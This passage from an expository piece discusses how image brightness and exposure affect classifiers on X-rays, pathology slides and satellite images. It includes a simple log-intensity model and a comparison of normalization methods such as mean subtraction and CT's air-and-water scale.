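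A more direct test of a network's response is to change the exposure of its test images. *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) did this by simulating X-rays taken with less radiation. Within groups of patients divided by sex or by view, the classifiers' predictions changed by an average of only 0.002 to 0.015, though some of the changes in accuracy were statistically significant. But less radiation mainly makes an X-ray noisier, and the machine's software usually corrects the brightness, so the small response is weak evidence about the effect of mean intensity. None of these medical studies changed the mean alone in the images given to an already trained network.

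### When brightness is evidence

Brightness can be a legitimate cue for a classifier to use. In satellite images, water is dark and bare soil is bright, so the 40 per cent that mean colours achieve on EuroSAT comes at least partly from real differences between types of land. The same may be true of Camelyon, since tumour cells often lie close together and their nuclei take up a dark stain. But laboratories also stain their samples to different depths. If most of the tumours came from a laboratory that used more stain, mean colours could predict the label because of that difference in staining.

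An X-ray image combines both kinds of information in one number. Suppose the machine sends out rays of intensity I₀, and the tissue in front of pixel i absorbs an amount aᵢ. The intensity that arrives is I₀·e^(−aᵢ), and its logarithm is

xᵢ = log I₀ − aᵢ.

The mean over the image is log I₀ − ā, where log I₀ depends on the exposure and ā, the average absorption, depends on the patient. Halving the exposure lowers every pixel by log 2, and so does an extra layer of tissue that absorbs half the rays everywhere, so a network that receives only the mean cannot distinguish the two.

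Subtracting each image's mean would remove the effect of exposure, but it would also remove the average density of the tissue. That is acceptable for finding a broken rib, which shows up as a difference between neighbouring pixels, but not for measuring breast density, where the radiologist is looking for dense tissue, which absorbs more of the rays. A better correction for breast density is to measure brightness relative to something of known density, such as the air beside the patient, where aᵢ is nearly zero. CT scanners routinely do this by reporting each value on a scale where air is −1,000 and water is 0, so a brighter scan means denser tissue rather than a longer exposure.

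Satellite images have no such fixed scale for land cover, because the land changes. A field that is bright soil in March may be dark green in June. A classifier trained only on spring images could use brightness for a sound physical reason and still mislabel the same field three months later.
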